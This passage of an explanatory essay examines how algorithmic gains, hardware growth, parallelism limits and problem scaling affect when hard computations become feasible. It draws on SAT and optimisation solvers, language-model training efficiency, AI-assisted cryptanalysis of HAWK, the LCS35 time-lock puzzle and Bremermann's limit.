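For a typical textbook problem, better algorithms shorten a 17-year wait by two to six years. Rates of improvement vary enormously around the median. About 14% of the families improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because someone replaced an exponential method with a much faster one. For nearly half of the families, a forecaster should count on hardware gains alone.

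The survey excludes approximate methods, which have improved a great deal and are often good enough in practice. It also ignores constant factors, so it misses gains from tuning and may credit algorithms that are faster only in theory. Some matrix multiplication algorithms, for example, scale well but have constant factors so large that nobody uses them. Sherry and Thompson found that such cases were rare in the algorithm families where they could count the steps. They also found that improvements had become less frequent since the 1970s, perhaps because some algorithms had already reached the theoretical optimum.

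### Old programs on new machines

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested the effects of better algorithms and better hardware separately. They took three SAT solvers released between 1996 and 2003 and three released between 2016 and 2019, and ran all six on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 logical formulas.

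| Solvers | Computer | Average number solved | Solved by at least one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1999 | 53 | 87 |
| Old | 2019 | 80 | 124 |
| New | 1999 | 94 | 124 |
| New | 2019 | 191 | 198 |

On average, 20 years of better software helped slightly more than 20 years of better hardware, and in the last column they helped equally. New hardware alone added 27 formulas to the average and new software alone added 41, but together they added 138. The combined gain may be larger because programmers had tuned the newer solvers for modern machines. A solver that won a major competition in 2019 solved only 77 formulas on the 1999 computer, fewer than the best old solver did on the new one.

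The old solvers provide a direct test of the brute-force forecast, because their methods stayed the same while the hardware improved. Moving to a computer 20 years newer raised the number of formulas that Siege (2003) solved from 37 to 93, but Grasp (1996) went from 73 to only 76.

All six solvers are based on clause learning. When the search reaches a dead end, the solver works out which combination of choices caused it and adds a rule against repeating that combination. To compare clause learning with the plain backtracking search it replaced, Fichte and colleagues also ran programs that Knuth had written in a uniform style. Clause learning on the 1999 computer solved 31 formulas, while backtracking on the 2019 computer solved four. When both programs simplified each formula first, backtracking on the new computer solved 45 and clause learning on the old one solved 31. The benefit of clause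 learning therefore depended on whether the programs also simplified the formulas.

The experiment doesn't give a doubling time, because the number of formulas solved is not a measure of speed. It also covers only one set of formulas, which Fichte and colleagues chose so that old solvers could solve some of them.

### Getting from unsolved to solved

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares the speed of the best commercial solvers of about 2001 with that of the best of 2020 on two kinds of optimisation problem. Linear programming finds, for example, the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of simple numerical constraints. Mixed-integer programming also requires some of the values to be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder.

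Hardware had become about 20 times faster for these problems. Algorithms had become about nine times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for mixed-integer programming, so the total gains were about 180-fold and 1,000-fold. A 1,000-fold gain over roughly 20 years is one doubling every two years, half the rate that the ten-year forecast requires. But the hardware figure compares individual desktop computers and doesn't account for their cost.

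These averages leave out the most impressive cases, 149 mixed-integer problems that the old solvers could not finish within 24 hours. Many of them now take seconds. Koch and colleagues reported them separately because including them would let a researcher produce almost any average. Each failure would count as the full time limit, so a longer limit or more failures would make the speedup look bigger.

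Better algorithms may help more than average with problems that are just out of reach. Koch and colleagues cite a study that found one solver's 2002 version was about 12 times faster than its 1997 version across all problems, but 528 times faster on those that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Part of that difference comes from selection, because choosing the problems on which the old version did worst exaggerates the improvement.

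Koch and colleagues describe a typical history for mixed-integer problems. An unsolved problem almost always becomes solvable because of a better algorithm. Better algorithms and faster hardware then both cut the time needed until the problem counts as easy, after which nearly all further gains come from hardware. This history counts against the brute-force forecast, which predicts that faster hardware will make the first solution possible.

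Linear programming fits the forecast better. Apart from problems too large for the old programs, the solvers of 2001 could solve nearly all of today's linear programs given enough time. One exception, a problem with 29 million variables, was beyond every program when it became public in January 2008. In April 2009 a solver finished it after 139 days. A modern program on a larger machine solves it in 16.5 hours, about 200 times faster. The passage of time does not guarantee progress, however. Five mixed-integer problems from a 2003 collection were still unsolved when Koch and colleagues wrote, despite substantial effort.

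Other estimates for the same field are much higher. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a benchmark of 1,892 mixed-integer problems on which solvers, run on fixed hardware, doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. That is about 19 doublings, whereas the 50-fold gain Koch and colleagues measured is fewer than six. The two comparisons use different problems and periods, and the benchmark includes problems that older solvers failed to finish. Hernandez and Brown also point out that the trend looks smooth partly because it averages many problems of varying difficulty. Progress on each problem can therefore still come in sudden jumps.

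*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates the combined gain from hardware and algorithms since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. Even a millionfold gain is only 20 doublings in about 25 years. Graphics chips may bring further progress. No leading solver used them in 2020, because they suit dense tables of numbers and solvers work mostly with sparse ones, but developers have since begun to use them effectively for linear programs.

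### Language models

The best-known estimated rate for language models is much faster than most of these. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of models and concluded that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Over roughly a decade, that made training about 22,000 times more efficient.

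*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced this gain. The researchers trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but the researchers measured only 7.9 when they combined the changes. After adding other researchers' estimates for better data and for techniques they had not tested, they could explain a gain of about 76-fold, far less than 22,000-fold.

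Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the size of the models. Before 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time. Developers then switched to the Transformer, the design behind today's models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, which takes more computation. This is a scale-dependent gain, an algorithmic improvement that saves more when more computation is used.

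Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023, about 10^22 operations, and obtained a total gain of 3,360-fold:

- The switch from the LSTM to an early form of the Transformer contributed a factor of 352.
- A better division of computation between larger models and more training text contributed 3.7.
- Everything else contributed 2.6.

The first two gains depend on scale. Together they account for about 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88%.

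The exact multipliers are uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so a small error in the measured trend becomes a large one when the trend is extended to 2023 budgets. The LSTM might also have done better if researchers had tuned it for as long as they have tuned Transformers. But the scale-dependent inventions still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two trends 25% larger or smaller. Their total is 6.5 times lower than the earlier estimate, and better training data may explain part of the difference. They did not test the effect of data, but they cite a September 2026 article from the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, on how much newer datasets might contribute.

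*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent and even higher estimate of the overall rate, with the computation needed for a given capability falling about sixfold a year, or halving every four and a half months. The study placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. It then estimated how much extra computation raises capability when the training method stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods and data.

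The range around that figure is from no improvement to 50-fold a year. The calculation depends on three families of Meta's Llama models, which the researchers used to measure the effect of computation alone. The yearly gain is fourfold or fivefold when estimated from two of the families, and 20-fold when estimated from the third. At sixfold a year, better algorithms alone would close a thousandfold gap in less than four years, but at the bottom of the range they would never close it.

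Ho, Denain and colleagues also assumed that the rate is the same for large and small training runs, because they lacked the data to test this. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the rate depends on the size of the run. The sixfold figure may still be reasonable for leading developers, especially as it covers models released after 2023, which Gundlach and colleagues did not analyze. It is unreliable for developers with much smaller budgets.

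### Why small users gain less

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a budget of 10^16 operations, roughly a millionth of the 2023 level, algorithmic progress since 2012 may amount to only about a 20-fold gain. That is a doubling every two and a half years, compared with one every 11 months for a developer working at the 2023 scale. If hardware also doubles every 1.7 years for both, the small user closes a thousandfold gap in about ten years and the large developer in about six. Both algorithmic doubling times are averages over 11 years, and most of the large developer's gain came from two changes.

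Some apparent progress in algorithms may come from growth in spending. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year if developers keep increasing training computation 4.1-fold a year. This requires no new inventions, because the Transformer, which dates from 2017, gives a greater advantage in larger training runs. The same series of models shows no growth in efficiency when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

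The choice of baseline can therefore make a forecast wrong even if every number in it is right. The 63% figure implies that the Transformer's saving grows roughly as computation to the power 0.35. Suppose the computation that a fixed budget buys doubles every 1.7 years. Effective compute then doubles every 1.3 years relative to an LSTM, because the saving grows too, but every 1.7 years relative to a Transformer. A developer who already uses a Transformer and estimated F on that basis has to use the slower rate, because the faster one would count the Transformer's benefit twice.

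Small users also find it harder to recognise a scale-dependent invention, since it may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test. Progress in algorithms may therefore depend on continued growth in computation. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* suggests a similar link for computing in general, because researchers may always have plenty of promising ideas that they cannot test until computers become faster. If so, a slowdown in hardware would eventually slow progress in algorithms too, and a forecaster who lengthened only D_hardware would still predict too early a date.

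### A jump worth 26 doublings

In code-breaking, a single new idea can reduce the work as much as decades of hardware progress. Cryptographers measure a system's strength in bits, where b bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^b operations. An attack that removes k bits divides the work by 2^k, which is equivalent to k doublings of computing power. Reducing a 128-bit system to 64 bits is equivalent to 64 doublings, or 64 years of progress at one doubling a year.

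HAWK is a digital signature system, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Researchers from Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, helped design it, according to Leiden's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a much faster attack. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found it with occasional guidance from one researcher. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

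The discovery cut the expected number of operations needed to attack HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 to 2^38, a 67-millionfold reduction. An attacker who could perform only 2^38 operations could now carry out the attack immediately, instead of waiting 26 years for enough computing power at one doubling a year, or 44 years at one every 1.7 years.

HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it to recover the key, but they did not know whether one could be found efficiently. The model found such a symmetry. An attacker still has to search through candidates, but far fewer of them.

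The computation needed for the new attack grows more slowly than for the old one, but still exponentially. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that designers could in theory restore the lost security by doubling the key size, which would make HAWK less efficient. Someone attacking an existing HAWK-256 key therefore keeps the gain of 26 doublings, but designers can cancel it for future keys. Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack even at the current key sizes.

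Anthropic announced a second result at the same time, against a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The best known attack included a step that guessed among 256 possibilities, which the model replaced with one that didn't need the guess. The new step took more work, but other optimisations made up for it, and the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster. That speedup is equivalent to between eight and ten doublings of computing power, but the attack remains impractical because it requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. Against several other systems, including the hash function SHA-1, the model found improvements of less than tenfold, or about three doublings at most.

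## Work that can be split among machines and work that cannot

Until about 2004, people could speed up an old program just by buying a new computer. Larus (2008), in *Spending Moore's Dividend*, reports that the speed of a single processor grew 40% to 50% a year over three decades, doubling every 1.7 to 2.1 years. All software benefited without being rewritten, including programs that did one thing at a time.

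The growth had two sources. Smaller transistors switch faster, so designers could raise the clock rate from 2 megahertz in Intel's 8080 of 1974 to 2.93 gigahertz in its Core 2 Duo of 2006. Designers also used extra transistors to find instructions in an ordinary program that could run at the same time. This second method raised performance per clock tick only 14-fold in nearly 20 years.

Both sources of speedup dwindled in the mid-2000s. Faster clocks produced more heat than a chip could get rid of, and most programs had too few independent instructions to make full use of a more elaborate processor. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, but designers now used the extra transistors to add processors. Heat has constrained designs ever since, and according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), engineers can no longer deal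 with a chip's power use separately from its speed. Improvements in compilers, which translate programs into a processor's instructions, do little to make up the difference. Larus cites an estimate that these improvements take 18 years to double a program's speed.

Price-performance figures do not show this change, because they add up the work of all the processors on a chip. The AI chips behind Epoch AI's 1.7-year doubling time reach their peak speeds only when thousands of arithmetic units work at once. The doubling time therefore applies only to methods that can keep that many units busy.

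### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Suppose a calculation takes one unit of time on one machine. A share s of it, the serial fraction, consists of steps that must follow one another, and the rest divides evenly among any number of machines. On N machines, the serial part still takes s, while the rest takes (1 − s)/N. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

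This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, the IBM computer designer who made the argument in 1967. As N grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. With a serial fraction of 1%, 1,000 machines are about 91 times as fast as one, and adding more machines can never make the work more than 100 times as fast.

| Machines | Speed-up, s = 0.1% | Speed-up, s = 1% | Speed-up, s = 10% |
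|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | just under 100 | just under 10 |

A small serial fraction barely delays modest speed-ups, but it limits how large they can get. Suppose that computing power doubles every year only because the same money buys twice as many machines of the same speed. Running a calculation with a 1% serial fraction 50 times faster takes 99 machines, so the wait is 6.6 years, instead of the 5.6 it would be if all the work could be split. Running it 99 times faster takes 9,801 machines and a wait of 13.3 years instead of 6.6. A thousandfold speed-up is impossible unless single processors also get faster or the serial part shrinks.

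John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, replied in 1988 that people with a larger machine usually run a larger calculation in the same time, rather than the same calculation faster. The part that grows is usually the part that can be split among machines. If a job on N machines spends a share s of its time on serial steps, one machine would need s + (1 − s)N times as long for the same job. If s is 1% and N is 1,000, the speed-up is about 990.

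The two results are consistent because they use different serial fractions. Gustafson measured his on the large machine. On a single machine, the serial steps of the same enlarged job would take about 0.001% of the time, and Amdahl's law with that value also gives a speedup of 990.

Amdahl's law applies to a single, fixed problem, and Gustafson's law applies to a family of problems in which bigger ones contain proportionally more work that can be divided. Molecular simulation involves both. The machines can divide up the atoms at each moment of simulated time, but they need the positions at one moment to calculate those at the next. A thousand times as many machines can therefore simulate roughly a thousand times as many atoms in the same running time, but they cannot follow the original atoms for a thousand times as long.

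### When money can replace waiting

If none of the work has to be done in sequence, N machines are N times as fast as one, and anyone with enough money can use more machines instead of waiting for faster ones. Searching for an encryption key can be split this way, and so can asking an AI model for many independent answers to the same question. Renters pay by the machine-hour, so 1,000 machines for one year cost the same as one machine for 1,000 years.

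Take a fully divisible calculation that needs 1,000 years on one H100 chip. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour, it costs about $20.6 million. A client with that much money can have the answer in a year by renting 1,000 chips, or in a month by renting 12,000, as long as enough chips are free to rent, which was not the case in the spring of 2026. A client with $20,000 has to wait for computing power per dollar to double about ten times, which takes 17 years at 1.7 years per doubling. That client's obstacle is money, so the forecast gives the date when the calculation becomes affordable, which is long after it becomes possible.

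For fully serial work, a larger budget helps only until it covers the fastest single machine on sale. The budget term drops out of the waiting-time formula, and D becomes the time it takes one machine's speed on one chain of steps to double. Many large calculations contain both kinds of work. Factoring a large number, for example, begins with a search that is easy to split among machines and ends with a matrix calculation that is hard to split.

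### The cost of moving data

Work with no serial steps can still slow down if processors have to wait for data. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) reports that Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 multiply-and-add operations a second on 8-bit numbers but can move only 3.35 trillion bytes a second to or from its main memory. To avoid waiting for data, the chip must perform about 299 operations for every byte it moves.

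A neural network's main work is multiplying tables of numbers, and the ratio of operations to bytes moved depends on the size of the tables. Multiplying two 896-by-896 tables takes 896³ operations. The chip has to read both tables and write a third, so at one byte per number it moves 3 × 896² bytes, and the ratio is about 299.

Halving every dimension divides the job among eight chips. Each chip has an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data, so it spends half its time computing and half waiting for data. Eight chips therefore finish the job only four times as fast as one, even before counting the time to combine their results.

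Chips also have to exchange data, and the links between them are usually slower than a chip's own memory. When the capacity of these links limits the speed of a training run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the share of time each chip spends computing to fall in inverse proportion to roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. A thousand times as many chips would then do only 100 to 180 times as much work. If growth in computing power came entirely from adding chips under these conditions, a doubling time of 1.7 years would lengthen to between 2.3 and 2.6 years.

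A second limit is latency, the delay before a message arrives or a chip finishes even a tiny operation. More links can carry more data at once, but they don't make the first byte arrive sooner. Once latency determines the running time, adding chips doesn't shorten it further.

### Problems that seem to be inherently serial

Some problems appear to consist almost entirely of steps that must be done in order. Among them is a large group called the P-complete problems. One computer can solve these in a reasonable time, but theorists do not expect any practical number of machines to solve them dramatically faster. One example is working out the output of a given logic circuit, where each gate's output can be computed only after the outputs of the gates that feed it.

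Cryptographers have put serial work to use. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to lock a message until a chosen time, such as a bid until an auction closes or a diary for 50 years. They needed a puzzle that extra computers would not speed up, just as "two women can't have a baby in 4.5 months". They rejected a puzzle based on key search, because N computers would solve it N times faster and a lucky solver might find the key early.

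The puzzle uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number such as 2, squares it, divides by a large number n and keeps the remainder, then squares that remainder, and so on for t rounds. If n is 253, the sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, because 16 squared is 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. Each round needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's creator chose the two primes whose product is n and can use them to compute the final result without going through every round. Everyone else must either carry out all t squarings or factor n, and factoring is far harder than the squarings if n is large enough.

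Rivest and colleagues knew of no way to split the chain among machines to any large degree. Cryptographers have since shown that, for a broad class of methods that use only standard arithmetic on the remainders, any substantial shortcut, even one that uses many processors, would also provide a way to factor n.

### The LCS35 puzzle

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary by sealing a time capsule. Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, created a puzzle called LCS35, meant to keep the capsule closed for another 35 years. Solving it required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings modulo a 2,048-bit (616-digit) number.

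Rivest built the growth of computing power into that number. In a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he explained that he had estimated a 1999 computer could perform 3,000 squarings a second in Java. At that speed the puzzle would have taken about 840 years. He assumed that speeds would rise by 22% a year until 2012, a 13-fold gain, and then by 7.5% a year until 2034, a further fivefold gain. The 22% figure came from a semiconductor industry roadmap that forecast clock rates of about 10 gigahertz by 2012, according to The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum that was supposed to be uncrackable* (2019). The solver was supposed to compute continuously for 35 years and move to the fastest available chip every year.

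Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, came across the puzzle by accident in 2015. According to Wired's *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*, he replaced the Java program with GMP, a free library for exact arithmetic on very large numbers, and ran the computation on one core of his home computer. He stopped it only for holidays and power cuts, and told almost nobody, in case someone with a faster processor overtook him. He got the answer on 15 April 2019. The computation took three years and three months according to Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), or three and a half years according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*.

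A second group, Cryptophage, nearly finished first. It used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a user can configure for one task, and a squaring method by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University in Turkey. The group started in mid-March 2019 and finished on 10 May, 25 days after Fabrot, who had started about three years earlier.

| Source of the speed | Year | Squarings per second | Time for the whole puzzle at that speed |
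|---|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate | 1999 | 3,000 | 840 years |
| Rivest's forecast | 2012 | 39,000 | 65 years |
| Rivest's forecast | 2034 | 195,000 | 13 years |
| Fabrot's processor core | to 2019 | about 780,000 | 3.25 years |
| Cryptophage's FPGA | 2019 | about 15 million | 2 months |

Fabrot's ordinary processor was about four times as fast as the best machine Rivest had expected in 2034, and the FPGA was nearly 80 times as fast. Rivest told his audience in 2019 that he had been within a factor of two. That is right for the date, since the puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35. Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* puts the error in computing speed at a factor of ten. Fabrot's average speed was about 15 times what Rivest's growth rates imply for 2016.

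The number of steps was exactly right, since nobody found a way around the squarings. The whole error was in how long each one would take. Rivest had been too optimistic about clock rates, which never came near 10 gigahertz because of heat. But processors came to do more in each clock cycle, and GMP was much faster than the original program. Some of that software gain was probably available in 1999, so the starting figure of 3,000 squarings a second may have been too low for a determined solver even then. Rivest also said he had not foreseen how capable and widely available FPGAs would become.

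The FPGA does parts of each squaring in parallel. Multiplying two long numbers involves many small multiplications that a chip can carry out together, but adding up the results is slow because a carry can pass along the whole length of the number, as when 1 is added to 9,999. Jane Street's article explains that Öztürk's design cuts the number into short pieces and gives each piece a spare bit, so a carry only has to reach the next piece. The chip then looks up parts of the remainder in precomputed tables. Rivest and colleagues had mentioned in 1996 that a small amount of parallel work might be possible within a squaring. It helped more than they had suggested, though Cryptophage's tenfold gain over software on a fast processor is also partly due to the specialised chip.

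It is unclear how much faster a single squaring can get. *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35* (Åberg, 2019) gives 70 nanoseconds per squaring for Cryptophage's chip. Wesolowski and Williams (2020), in *Lower bounds for the depth of modular squaring*, proved that for 2,048-bit numbers the signal must pass through at least 12 simple logic gates in a row. If each gate takes 10 picoseconds, that is 0.12 nanoseconds, so the proof does not rule out a speedup of several hundredfold. Actual designs have come nowhere near that speed. The winner of one round of a later fast-squaring competition estimated that a scaled-up version of his design would need a little over two months for LCS35, about as long as Cryptophage's chip.

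The puzzle also supports the advice to wait before starting a long calculation. At Rivest's growth rates, the first 13 years of continuous work would have completed only about 7% of the squarings. From 1999 to Fabrot's start, the speed of squaring on an ordinary processor doubled about every 2.1 years, including software improvements. Gottbrath and colleagues' rule then gives an ideal running time of three years, so Fabrot happened to start at nearly the best time for someone using an ordinary processor. Waiting until 2019 and renting an FPGA was better still. At Jane Street's figure of less than $3 an hour, two months' rental cost under $4,500.

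Rivest has since set a harder puzzle, with 2^56 squarings and a 3,072-bit n, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an expected solving time of at least 15 years, until 2034. At Cryptophage's speed of 70 nanoseconds each, the squarings would take 160 years. To finish by 2034, a solver who started in 2019 would have to average more than ten times that speed, on numbers 1.5 times as long. The puzzle was still unsolved at the end of 2023, according to Gribok, Pasca and Langhammer (2023). Rivest also offered shorter "milestone" versions, which let observers follow progress before anyone solves the full puzzle.

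### Serial steps in AI training

AI developers have so far been able to train larger models by adding chips, but training consists of steps that must run in order. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The next step uses the adjusted parameters, so it has to wait for them. Within a step, the data must also pass through the model's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards.

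Chips can divide everything else. Each chip can take part of the batch, part of each layer's tables, or some of the layers. When chips split up the layers, several small batches move through them at once, like cars on an assembly line. In models made up of separate "expert" networks, chips can also take different experts.

A larger batch gives the chips more work to divide and can reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. Each batch provides an estimate of how to change the parameters, and once that estimate is precise enough, more text barely improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula in which the progress per step is the greatest possible progress divided by 1 + c/b, where b is the batch size and c is the critical batch size. A batch of the critical size achieves half of the maximum, and one ten times larger achieves 91%, which is only 1.8 times the progress for ten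 times the computation.

The critical batch size grows as models improve, but probably too slowly to keep the number of sequential steps from growing. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it rises with the sixth root of training computation. A run with 1,000 times the computation would then use about 32 times as much text in batches three times as large, so it would need ten times as many steps. They also estimate that the model would have about 2.5 times as many layers. About 25 times as many operations would therefore have to run in sequence, and a developer who still wanted to finish in three months would have to complete each one 25 times faster.

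They calculate the resulting limit for a three-month run as follows:

- A model with 100 blocks of layers needs at least 400 table multiplications in sequence per step. At 9 microseconds each, including communication, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months therefore allow at most about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens (words or parts of words) in a batch, the model can process about 9 × 10^15 tokens.
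- At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 4.4 × 10^14 parameters. Training it takes about 2 × 10^31 operations.

A three-month run cannot exceed roughly that size, however many chips it uses. A run twice as long could use about four times as much computation, because the amount of text and the size of the model could both double.

Moving data becomes a problem much earlier. H100 chips connected by ordinary links between servers would spend a lot of time waiting for data in runs above about 10^28 operations. Faster links already on sale in 2024 could raise that threshold to about 10^30. The largest run at the time had used about 10^26 operations, so a run a thousand times larger would pass the first threshold but stay well below the final limit. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since then, as Epoch AI's trend suggests, they will reach 10^28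 in the autumn of 2027.

These are rough estimates from a simplified model of training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the limits uncertain by a factor of ten to 100, because computation rises with the square of the batch size in the calculation. If batches can grow faster than they assume, as one study of language models found, runs could be about 1,000 times larger before efficiency suffers. But the model leaves out some of the data that real training has to move, which makes the limits look further away than they are.

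Faster links between chips could raise the final limit by at most another factor of 100, in their view. Beyond that, developers would need new research to find training methods that work with much larger batches, or models with fewer, wider layers that perform as well as today's.

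## What a doubling buys as problems grow

Doubling computing power rarely doubles the size of the problem that can be solved, even when the work divides perfectly among machines. The gain in size can vary widely, as two nearly identical calculations show.

For a two-by-two table of numbers, with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, both use one product for every way of picking a single number from each row and column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts some of them. A 13-by-13 table has more than six billion such products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Gaussian elimination finds the determinant without computing nearly all of them, and takes roughly n³ operations for n rows. The standard exact method for the permanent, published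 in 1963, takes roughly n × 2^n. With 1,000 times the computation, a programmer can therefore find the determinant of a table with ten times as many rows, but the permanent of a table with only nine more rows.

If the number of steps needed to solve a problem of size n grows as n^k, then F times the computation multiplies the largest solvable size by F^(1/k). If the number of steps grows as 2^n, F times the computation adds log2(F) to that size, so a thousandfold increase adds about ten, whether the size was 50 or 5,000. The table starts from a largest solvable size of 100.

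| How cost grows | Largest size with 1,000 times the computation | Doublings needed to reach size 200 |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100,000 | 1 |
| n² | about 3,160 | 2 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 3 |
| 2^√n | about 400 | 4 |
| 1.3^n | 126 | 38 |
| 2^n | about 110 | 100 |
| n! (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n) | 101 | 721 |

At one doubling a year, the last column also gives the wait in years. The ten-year forecast is still right for every fixed instance with a thousandfold gap, including the problem of size 110 whose required computation grows as 2^n. But ten years of progress will not bring much larger problems of that kind within reach. Factoring large numbers falls between the polynomial rows and the fully exponential ones.

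Even when a problem's running time is polynomial, more computing power may not bring rapid progress. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines searching Facebook for 300 people who are all friends with one another. The number of groups to check grows roughly as the 300th power of the number of users. With a thousand times the computing power, the same search could handle a network only 2.3% larger in the same time.

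A better algorithm can lower the exponent. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent for multiplying two square tables of numbers is exactly 2.25, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* ("OpenAI and Anthropic present proofs of the 47-year-old conjecture VP ≠ VNP"). At that exponent, a thousandfold increase in computation allows tables about 21 times larger instead of ten times larger. The practical benefit depends on how well the method runs on real hardware.

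### One very large tour

Size alone can also make a fixed instance look harder than it is. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun, a Danish computer scientist, found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. Anyone could check its length, but nobody knew whether a shorter one existed. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, less than a hundredth of one percent. It took them until May 2004 to prove that no shorter route existed, and the whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor.

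The number of possible routes has nearly 99,000 digits, too many to check one by one, so the researchers' program calculated a minimum length for a whole group of routes at once and discarded the group if that minimum was no shorter than Helsgaun's route. This is brute force only in the broad sense. Koch and colleagues estimated that hardware became about 20 times faster at such problems in the two decades to 2020. If that is right, one desktop computer could repeat the work in about four years.

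How long one tour took to solve is a poor guide to how long another will take. In 2006 researchers solved an instance with 85,900 points, which came from chip design, in about 136 processor-years. It had 3.4 times as many points as the Swedish tour but took less than twice as much computer time. Another instance of the same size might take far longer, because no known method is fast on every instance. A forecaster has to estimate F for each problem, usually by running part of the calculation.

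### Bremermann's limit

In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann worked out an upper limit on the speed of any physical computer. A machine of mass m contains at most mc² of energy, according to Einstein's formula. Quantum mechanics links energy to frequency through Planck's constant, h, so a system with energy E can pass through only about E/h distinguishable states a second. Together these give a limit of c²/h, or roughly 10^50 bits a second per kilogram.

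Present machines are far below this limit. A chip such as the H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a kilogram of such chips would need more than 110 doublings to reach it. But exponential problems use up doublings quickly. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for ten billion years, would process fewer than 10^93 bits, too few to try every setting of 309 on–off switches. If it needed to process only one bit per key, the same computer could try all 256-bit keys in about two and a half minutes, but trying all 512-bit keys would take more than 10^71 years.

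Bremermann's derivation is rough, but a more careful one would barely change the conclusion. A later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin allows about four times as many operations, enough for only two more switches. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, enough for fewer than 400 switches. A quantum computer could search N possibilities in about √N steps, which would at most double the number of switches.

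Bremermann's limit applies to methods that try possibilities one at a time. The Swedish tour had vastly more than 10^93 possible routes, yet researchers found the best one with the computers of 2004. The limit can therefore rule out strict brute force for a problem, but other methods may still solve it.

### Which exponential costs are unavoidable

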